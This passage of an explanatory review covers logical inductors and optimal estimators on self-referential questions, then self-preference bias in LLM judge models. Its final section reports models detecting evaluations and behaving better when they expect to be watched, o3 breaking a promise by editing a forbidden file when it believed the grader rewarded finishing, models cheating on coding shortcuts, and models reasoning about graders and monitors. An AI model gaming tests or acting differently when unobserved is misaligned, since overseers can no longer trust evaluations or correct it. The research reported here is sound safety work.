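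Logical inductors learn to answer most questions about their own probabilities. Given a series of questions such as "is today's probability for this statement above 70%?", they become almost certain of the correct answers, except when the probability is very close to the threshold. The margin around the threshold where they can fail shrinks towards zero over time, but the probabilities of the paradoxical statements always stay inside it.

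These guarantees cover some rare inputs that an ordinary average misses. For statements that the axioms settle, Garrabrant and colleagues consider any endless selection of days that an efficient rule can pick out. Over those days, however rare, the average difference between the forecasts and the truth keeps returning to about zero. But the forecasts can be arbitrarily bad on a finite number of days. Someone could set every probability on day 23 to zero, and the result would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses computing time inefficiently and has only poor bounds on how long it takes to learn.

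### Estimators with the smallest average error

Vanessa Kosoy developed a different approach, which judges probabilities by their average error on a stated distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of this work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that Kosoy's *optimal polynomial-time estimators* assign probabilities to an entire family of questions at once. Let f(x) be the correct answer to question x, as a number between 0 and 1. An efficient estimator P is optimal if, for every efficient competitor Q,

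average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + δ

where δ becomes negligible as the questions get longer and the estimators get more time. Estimators may also use *advice*, a string of extra information built into the program, which nobody may be able to compute in practice. With advice, an optimal estimator always exists. Without it, one may not.

A guarantee of this kind can fail on self-referential inputs because they are rare. Suppose an optimal estimator gives a probability of 50% to each of a million equally likely yes-or-no questions. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 25% chance that both answers in a pair are "yes", and Kosoy proves that this method is optimal on average over random pairs. But if both questions are the same, the right probability is 50%. When a reader raised this objection in the discussion of *Optimal predictors and conditional probability*, the reply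 was that the theorem doesn't carry over to identical pairs because they are rare among random pairs. In this example they make up one pair in a million, so the error on them hardly affects the average.

### When predictors refer to each other

The proof that optimal estimators exist assumes that f is fixed, so that some advice gives a smaller average error than the rest. Kosoy's forum post *Reflection with optimal predictors* (2016) considers systems in which the correct answers depend on the predictors themselves, such as a game in which each player predicts the others. Changing the advice to reduce the error then also changes f, and the new f may require different advice. The statement that its own forecast is below 1/2 is an example. When it is true, the best forecast is 100%, which makes it false. The best forecast is then 0%, which makes it true again. The search for the best advice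 never ends, so the earlier existence theorems don't apply.

Kosoy solves this by letting the advice be random. In a simplified example, suppose a predictor can output only whole percentages, and its advice makes it output 49% with probability 0.495 and 50% with probability 0.505. The statement is true only if the output is 49%, so it is true with probability 0.495, exactly halfway between the two outputs. The two outputs are therefore equally good, and every other whole percentage is worse, so the predictor can't improve by changing its output.

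In the general case, Kosoy's proof uses a fixed-point argument like the one used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise. The argument requires the correct answers to depend continuously on the collection of predictor programs. Averaging over random advice smooths out jumps like the one at 1/2, because a small change in how often the predictor outputs 49% causes only a small change in the statement's average truth. Kosoy also proves a theorem for non-random advice, but only for finite systems in which the correct answers change gradually with the predictions.

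The theorem measures error against the statement's average truth, which is 0.495 in the example. Each time, the statement is either true or false, and the squared error against that result is still about 0.25, so the theorem doesn't provide a right answer to the original statement.

The theorem also does not show how to find the advice. Kosoy says it may come from a very large computation, or even one that no computer could carry out. A commenter on a related post, *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*, points out that computer scientists have no polynomial-time method for finding even approximate equilibria in general games.

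### Which of these errors can training remove?

A tester can tell whether training could remove an error by keeping the question fixed, imagining that the model gave a different answer, and checking whether the correct answer would change too.

| Question | Correct answers | Could a better system give one? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this formula about an older solver's mistakes satisfiable? | one, whatever the new solver outputs | yes |
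| Would your answer to this other question be even or odd? | one, if the model answers consistently | yes |
| Will you give this statement a probability above 1/2? | two: 0% and 100% | yes |
| Will you give this statement a probability below 1/2? | none | no |

When a SAT solver gets a formula wrong, it makes an ordinary error. The correct answer doesn't change, so a developer can fix the error by adding the formula and its answer to a list. If P ≠ NP, every efficient solver will still get some other formulas wrong.

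When a language model predicts its own behaviour, the correct answer may change during training. A model that learns to predict how often it refuses certain requests may also start to refuse them more or less often. Developers then need to measure its behaviour again before they score the predictions. The task still has a correct answer once the model stops changing.

If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", no system can be trained to correctly answer a question like "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", because both answers are wrong. Every system fails such questions, so they don't help distinguish between systems. The tester can allow a third answer, or ask about a forecast that the system has already made. "Did you give that statement a probability below 1/2 yesterday?" has one correct answer, and a system with a record of its forecasts can look it up.

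## Do language models judge their own outputs differently?

An essay's quality doesn't depend on the grade its author gives it, so testers can compare a language model's grade for its own essay with the opinions of people or other models. This matters because developers now use *judge models*, language models that grade or compare outputs, to score benchmarks, choose between systems and provide feedback during training. The judge is sometimes also the model under test. *Self-preference* is a judge model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

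### What a validation score can hide

Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with people. Suppose people and a judge each mark 1,000 outputs from many models as acceptable or not, and they agree on 900, or 90%. The judge wrote 50 of these outputs, and it agrees with people on only 30 of them, or 60%. It agrees on 870 of the other 950, or 91.6%, so the lower agreement on its own outputs reduces the overall rate by only 1.6 points. If a developer then uses the model to grade only its own outputs, the agreement rate is 60%.

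The direction of the judge's errors also affects the measured success rate. Suppose people accept 25 of the judge's 50 outputs, and the judge disagrees with them on 20. If only the judge accepts those 20, the measured success rate is 90% instead of 50%. If ten disagreements go each way, the measured rate is the correct 50%. The agreement rate is 60% in both cases. Checking the judge's own outputs separately helps, but with only 50 of them, the 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

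Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, found a similar gap in their own reference judges. They had Llama 3.1 8B choose between its own news summaries and those of GPT-3.5, and used a majority vote of three other models to decide which summary was better. People agreed with the majority on 80.2% of 283 decisions, but on only 43.8% of the cases in which Llama chose its own summary and the majority preferred the other one. (The published rates imply that these cases made up between 11% and 22% of the total.) Lower agreement is expected where models disagree, since many of these cases are close calls. Still, the researchers counted these cases as self-preference, and in them the majority vote predicted people's preferences no better than chance.

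### The claim that models recognise and favour their own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote them. All three favoured their own summaries to some extent. In a separate test, each model had to identify the summary it had written, and GPT-4 was correct 73.5% of the time.

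Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using comparisons from 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. Across the differently trained versions, a model's preference for its own text increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise that text. They took this as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it.

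They acknowledged that they had not controlled for quality, and a model that writes better summaries ought to prefer them. They addressed this indirectly by noting that, for any two models, the rates at which each chose its own summary over the other's added up to more than 100%. If one model chooses its own summary 70% of the time and the other does so 50% of the time, both choose their own on at least 20% of the articles, and they can't both be right. But this could also happen if each model writes to a particular standard and judges by the same one, without recognising its own summaries.

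There are at least six possible reasons why a judge's own output might get a higher score:

| Explanation | Why the judge's own output scores higher | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Real quality | It is better | Have other judges rate the same output |
| Uncertainty | The judge can't tell which answer is right, and guesses | Replace its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer |
| Familiarity | The judge finds the wording easy to predict | Compare equally predictable outputs |
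| Self-recognition | The judge identifies the text as its own | Train it to identify other text as its own |
| Labels | The prompt names the judge as the author | Change the label and keep the output |
| Shared taste | All models prefer text written by models | Check whether other models like it as much |

### When the judge can't tell which answer is right

A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so researchers often test for favouritism using only questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time without any bias towards itself.

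Their control keeps the question and the better answer but replaces the judge's inferior answer with an inferior one from another model. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

P(vote for its own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

On mathematics problems that it had got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own answer with an average probability of 54%, compared with 34% for other models' wrong answers, so a self-preference of 20 percentage points remained. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities were 33% for its own wrong answers and about 38% for other models'.

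Over 37,448 comparisons, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining 10.4% averages very different results, some of them negative. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points, while Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers 13 points less often than for other models' wrong answers.

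When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 summary experiment with this control, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. These tests were small, with 59 to 173 summaries each. Another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior.

Two inferior answers may not be equally bad, which could distort the comparison, but the results were similar when the researchers used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This check also makes it less likely that the remaining self-preference is just a mistaken belief that the judge applies both when answering and when judging.

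### Grading against a checklist

Self-preference might disappear under *rubric-based* grading, in which the judge decides whether an output meets each of a list of yes-or-no criteria instead of choosing the output it prefers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with 12 models, each of which wrote outputs and judged the outputs of all 12. For two of the benchmarks, a program could check whether an output met each criterion.

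They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instruction-following, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were too close to 1 to be statistically significant. The ratios varied much more on programming tasks, from 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B to about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on these tasks, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a developer choosing a judge by average accuracy would have picked the one with the highest ratio. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it made few mistakes about other models' code.

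GPT-5 is also a strong programmer, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore sorted the programs into four groups by how often all 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group but still between 7 and 15 in the other three. For the smaller GPT-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 6 overall to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias.

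The third benchmark, HealthBench, grades medical advice against criteria that people wrote, some of them subjective. The reference was a majority vote of models from five families. After an adjustment for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than the reference did, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 points more. Two Llama judges wrongly passed their own outputs less often than those of unrelated models.

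GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick all scored 0.64 on HealthBench's standard test for validating judges, even though their self-preference ratios on the benchmark were 1.54, 0.93 and 0.71, respectively.

### Familiar text and recognised text

In 2024 Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges give higher scores to text with low *perplexity*, meaning text the judge can easily predict. A model's own text would then score higher because it is familiar. Pombal and colleagues tested this on nine open models by comparing only the most predictable quarter of outputs. The ratio for code was still 1.48, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the effect there. For medical advice it was 1.03, but these judges showed little self-preference on that benchmark even before this restriction.

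They also asked each judge whether it had written each output. The ratio was 1.88 on code that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 on the rest of its code. This seems to support self-recognition, but overrating could also explain it. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that models tend to identify text as their own when they rate it highly. A judge that overrates a piece of code would be more likely both to identify it as its own and to pass it.

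St. Amand and colleagues tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models were good at picking out their own text when it was paired with a weaker model's, but often did worse than chance when it was paired with a stronger model's. The difference in strength, measured by public ratings, explained between 23% and 34% of the variation in each model's accuracy. Even against a rival of equal strength, the researchers estimated that 21 of 23 model set-ups would score above chance in the most common format. Accuracy also depended on the subject and on how the researchers presented the texts, which helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed.

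To test whether learning to recognise its own text changes how a model ranks it, the researchers trained three smaller models to do so and then had them rank answers to 805 instructions. GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers higher by as much as 0.76 places on average, and Qwen 3 30B by 0.45, but Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own lower in five of seven conditions. When the researchers instead trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Training a model to identify text as its own can therefore raise that text's rank, even if another model wrote it. These results don't show whether this also happens in judges without such training.

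### Changing the label but not the output

A prompt can also tell the judge directly who wrote something. To separate the effect of being told from the effect of style, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge outputs that contained none of their own wording (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*). Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The selections still differed enough by model that a simple classifier could identify the source 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

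Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. However, Kimi K2.6, which had the largest gap, also made selections that nearly every other judge rated highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary by judge also found no significant average self-preference, but the differences between judges were large, with a standard deviation of at least 0.4 points.

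The researchers then took selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each one either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The average scores were:

| Who made the selection | Label: the judge | Label: another model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labeling an output as the judge's own changed its score by about 0.43 points, while its true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to outputs labeled as their own. With research proposals, the label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility.

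### A taste that models share

If all models favor a certain style, a judge may rate its own text highly without preferring it to other models' text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) uses data from a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models described the same products, research papers and films, and each then chose between a model's description and a person's. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's 36% of the time.

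The models showed little extra preference for their own text. They chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, after adjusting for each writer's appeal and each judge's general taste, the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting an extra preference of 5 points, and one above about 4 points is unlikely given the data.

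The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment never asked a judge to choose between its own text and another model's. Żatuchin also discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Still, the result means that replacing one judge with another may not help when models are compared with people, because the new judge probably has the same preference.

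### Attempts to remove the bias

Hiding which model wrote each output is not enough to prevent self-preference, since most of these experiments found it with the names hidden. Using a different model from the same company as the judge may not be enough either. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues never let a judge score its own output, and by Żatuchin's account they still found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Panels of judges from different families do better. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 as the judge with a majority vote of five models, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from about 20 to 4.

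Barzdukas and colleagues tried to change the judge itself. They averaged Llama's internal activations separately for biased and unbiased choices, then took the difference. Adding this difference, called a *steering vector*, to the activations during later judgements should push the model towards unbiased choices. They also found a vector by numerical optimisation, and compared both vectors with further training on the reference judges' verdicts. The table shows how many of Llama's original choices each method changed when the prompt didn't name the authors.

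| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Correct choices of the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Vector from optimisation | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

An ideal method would change 100% of the choices in the first column and none in the other two. A judge that always voted against itself would score 100%, 100% and 0%, and the vector from averages is closer to that than to the ideal. The 97% is also doubtful because, in the human check, people agreed with the reference judges on fewer than half of the "unjustified" choices. Reversing nearly all of them probably moved Llama away from people's opinions about as often as towards them. A prompt that warned the judge about self-preference corrected none of its unjustified choices.

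### How large is the effect, and when does it appear?

The strongest recent evidence for self-preference is from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. The measure of bias compares ranks for the same answer:

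average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the others gave them about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest, so its bias was only 0.97 places.

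Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't yet show which judges were most mistaken. But if each question has one correct ranking, the judges placed their own answers about 1.07 places too high on average, whatever that ranking is. This estimate accounts for the fact that when a judge moves its own answer up one place, the other seven move down by an average of a seventh of a place, so each place of undeserved promotion adds 8/7 of a place to the average gap. Random guessing would not produce this pattern, but it could arise if the judges have different standards and each writes and grades by its own.

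Showing the models' names reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 places. A model may not connect its product name with itself, which could explain the apparent conflict with Chae and colleagues' label experiment, where the labels explicitly marked a selection as the judge's own.

Another November study, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), found no self-preference. A judge scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the consensus of three other judges, and below it in three of four conditions. The summaries were similar in length, which removes one possible advantage. But only one model judged itself, and the test could detect only effects about as large as the ordinary disagreements between judges, some of which exceeded 10 points. A larger study by Yang and colleagues, mentioned in Żatuchin's review, tested 20 judges on pairs of equal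 quality. Eight judges favoured their own outputs and nine favoured the other model's.

These results support the view that some models favor their own outputs when judging, but not that every model does so by the same amount. Much of the apparent bias in early studies was uncertainty or real quality, and the average bias across many judges can be close to zero even when individual judges have large biases. The largest effects come from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 models, in code checking and in ranking medical answers. Among the open models that Pombal and colleagues tested in several formats, comparing two outputs directly produced much more self-preference than checking criteria one at a time. A developer who wants a model to grade itself therefore needs evidence about how that model judges its own outputs in the format the developer will use.

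## Do language models behave differently when an input reveals a test?

A developer can check how a judge model treats its own outputs by comparing its grades for them with other judges' grades. Finding out how a model behaves when its input contains no signs of a test is harder, because the prompts that testers write for this purpose may contain such signs.

### When the unusual inputs fill the test

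Most of the subsets in earlier sections made up a small share of the test, so failures on them hardly affected the average. Inputs that look like tests are rare in ordinary use but can make up most of a test set. The average then mostly reflects behavior on those inputs, because the test includes few ordinary ones.

Suppose 90% of the prompts in a safety test look like tests, compared with 0.1% of the prompts in ordinary use. A model misbehaves on 1% of the prompts that look like tests and on 20% of all others. Its misbehaviour rate is then 2.9% in the test (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%) and almost 20% in ordinary use. Adding more test prompts in the same proportions would make the 2.9% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 20%.

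The R/p limit still holds, but here the ordinary-looking prompts are the small subset. They make up 10% of the test, so with a measured rate of 2.9%, the rate on them could be as high as 29%. If they made up only 1% of the test, the measured rate would fall to about 1.2%, and the limit would rise to 100%.

Usage records give a rough idea of how rarely tests come up in ordinary use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied *metagaming*, or reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors outside the scenario in a prompt. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic. On alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, one version of OpenAI's o3 model said in 20.6% of runs that it might be in such a test. These rates come from different models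 and measures, so only the rough size of the gap is informative.

### How well can models tell?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness as an ability, by asking models directly. It used 746 transcripts of chats and of longer tasks such as coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. Twelve models served as judges, each answering up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation or whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

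The researchers chose the questions separately for each judge, because questions that work well for one model can leave another close to guessing. They tried all 21,699 sets of up to five questions from a list of 20, using a fifth of the transcripts. Because a search that wide can pick a set that did well by luck, they also checked four models on transcripts not used to choose the questions. There, the chosen questions did about as well as an earlier fixed set or better.

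Each judge's result is an AUROC, the chance that it gives a random test transcript a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model did best, with AUROCs rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. Four open models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81. All three companies have since released newer models, which would probably do better if the trend continued.

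Some of this apparent skill may be a reaction to writing style. In a separate experiment, six models each produced transcripts of ordinary use, and all six scored how test-like they seemed, with about 50 transcripts for each pairing of writer and judge. None of the transcripts came from a test, so the writer should not have affected the scores. Yet every judge found Claude's transcripts the least test-like. The average score was 0.41 for Claude's, 0.53 for OpenAI's models and 0.60 for Gemini's, and the writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Self-preference doesn't explain this, since judges gave nearly the same average score to transcripts from their own family (0.50) as to those from other families (0.52).

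The confound matters because a benchmark's ordinary transcripts usually come from a mixture of models, and the mixture can change which judge ranks highest. Having the judge rewrite the end of each conversation did not help, since the original writer's identity still accounted for at least 8.4% of the variation even after the judge replaced the last nine messages. Li and colleagues recommend using ordinary transcripts from the judge's own family. Where such transcripts are missing, they adjust the scores slightly for the writer and the type of conversation. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 does not include that adjustment.

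A judge's answer also depends on how the question defines a test. Two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench and GDPval, use realistic software and office tasks. When asked whether the motive was to get something done or to measure performance, GPT-5.4 chose measurement for at most 5% of transcripts from these benchmarks, but it classified more than 89% of them as tests when asked where they came from. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of real work.

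Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. This is valid only if the judges answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The judges also read finished transcripts, while a model in the middle of a task has to act before seeing the rest. The ordinary transcripts came from public collections, which may differ from any company's real traffic.

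### What an AUROC of 0.89 makes possible

A model could flag a transcript as a test whenever its suspicion score passes some threshold. Let h be the hit rate, the share of test transcripts it flags, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary transcripts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. Plotting h against f for every threshold gives a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the area under this curve is the AUROC.

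Let J be the largest gap between h and f at any threshold. The curve then never rises above the line h = f + J. That line cuts off a triangle in the top left corner of the plot, with two sides of length 1 − J, and the area under the curve cannot include the triangle:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)²/2

Solving for J gives

J ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

If the AUROC is 0.89, some threshold has a hit rate at least 53 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, because 1 − √(2 × (1 − 0.89)) is about 0.53. For 0.76, the lowest score in the study, the gap is at least about 31 points.

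For example, the alarm might go off for 73% of the test transcripts and 20% of the ordinary ones. A model that behaved well when the alarm went off and badly otherwise would misbehave on 80% of the ordinary transcripts, but a tester who saw only the test transcripts would report 27%.

Unlike the AUROC, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common tests are. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, then 1,000 conversations produce about 200 false alarms and an average of 0.73 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in 250 is correct. A model that became cautious at every alarm would also be cautious in a fifth of its ordinary conversations.

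This calculation shows how much a model's behavior could differ between the two groups, given its ability to tell them apart. A model could separate the groups perfectly and still behave the same way in both.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Testers often look for signs that a model is aware of being tested in the reasoning it writes before it answers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activations of six open models (7 billion to 49 billion parameters) with what the models wrote.

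A *probe*, a simple detector that reads activations, was built from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations between the two gave a direction, and the probe scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. At each model's best layer, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7, which randomly chosen directions did not achieve. But benchmark questions are also tidier than users' messages and cover different subjects, so the probe may partly detect those differences.

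The researchers then gave each model 1,000 questions from a test of honesty and sampled three answers to each. GPT-5.4 rated every answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The probe's scores hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model and layer. In four of the six models, the correlation was no higher than for random directions.

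The correlations are weak partly because few answers receive a rating above 0. If only a share q of answers does, the rank correlation cannot exceed about √(3q(1 − q)), even if those answers have the most extreme probe scores. The model that mentioned tests least did so in 0.17% of answers, which caps its correlation at about 0.07. For the model that mentioned them most, in 6.1% of answers, the cap is about 0.41, so its low correlation is evidence that the two measures diverge.

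Heidari and colleagues also pushed the activations of four models towards the evaluator side of the probe's direction. The models then mentioned tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the 0–3 scale. So the direction can affect what a model writes, even though it poorly predicts which prompts will elicit such remarks. The experiment measured only remarks about tests, not misbehaviour.

Stated awareness is therefore a poor estimate of what a model can detect, but it is easy to measure, and it has risen quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, according to the studies that Li and colleagues review, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly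 the American level within a few months. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested that the results would be unreliable.

A figure such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% is a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show whether the model can tell tests from ordinary conversations. A model that mentioned tests in 80% of ordinary conversations too would have the same hit rate but couldn't tell the two apart. Raising the possibility of a test is also weaker than concluding that there is one.

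### Changing what a model believes

To measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, it is better to keep the task fixed and change the belief. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is a poor method, because models probably mention tests more in crude, implausible scenarios and may behave differently in those scenarios for other reasons.

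Li and colleagues report that Anthropic and two other groups have shown that strengthening or removing directions in a model's activations linked to awareness of being tested changes behaviour relevant to safety. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company identified internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training and suppressed some of them. Many of these features were associated with fake or suspicious content. When the feature for fake or suspicious content was suppressed, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, which made it more like its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

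This suggests that some of the new model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them. But a feature that responds to suspicious content may also help a model detect harmful requests, in which case suppressing it would cause misbehaviour with or without a test.

In July 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI instead used training to change a model's beliefs. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the set-up. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the opposite about both. The researchers didn't state these beliefs in the prompt because that could have revealed the test. Each copy then got a programming task that it could finish only by editing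 a certain file, and had to promise a supervisor not to edit that file.

A version of o3 from late in training broke its promise in 87% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The leaders always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so a model that followed the leaders would have shown the reverse pattern. The result is strong evidence that this version of o3 acted on its beliefs about grading. It had not yet had safety training, so the rates do not describe the model that OpenAI released.

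The simplest way to test this is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a programming task with a tempting shortcut. The table shows how often two Claude models took the shortcut.

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
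| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but cut the newer model's cheating by about four fifths. The experiment covers one task and one sentence, which peralice selected as the most telling change from earlier trials, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Other tests of Fable 5.2 support the suspicion, though. It cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of tasks designed to elicit cheating, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it did exploit unintended weaknesses in an ordinary benchmark task. peralice concluded that the improvement was limited to traps that the model could distinguish from real work.

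### Reasoning about graders

A model can start reasoning about tests even if developers don't teach it about them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked o3 during a stage of training that rewarded it for solving problems, before any safety training. The share of alignment-test runs in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% at the start of that stage to the 20.6% mentioned above by the end, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability, but metagaming in the wider sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also occurred in a scenario where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

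In one scenario, o3 filled in a private survey that would decide what powers it received, then had to send a copy to a safety board that would object to overly power-seeking answers. As training went on, the model speculated more about hidden checks and what would earn a reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning.

Incentives affected how much o3 reasoned about the test. In another scenario, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased during training. When they changed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment, this reasoning did not increase, even though they still told the model that it was being evaluated.

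Later alignment training had mixed effects. The share of runs with metagaming and the share with misbehaviour changed as follows between the end of the problem-solving stage and the released o3:

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| High scores block deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

In both scenarios the two rates moved together, but much else also changed between the stages of training being compared. The fall in the second row has at least two possible causes. The model may have learned to report the log honestly for its own sake, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about graders. In March 2026 Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell these apart.

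If a model behaves well only because it expects monitoring, we can't count on it to behave well outside tests when it expects none. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that might infer from a user's sensitive data that nobody keeps the logs.

### Knowing the purpose of the test

A model that detects a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use, on long tasks in which the model meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

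The researchers then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose substantially lowered them. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model that recognises a test can fail it by guessing wrongly what the graders reward. For example, if the test checks whether the model refuses a dangerous instruction, a model that believes graders reward obedience will follow the instruction and fail.

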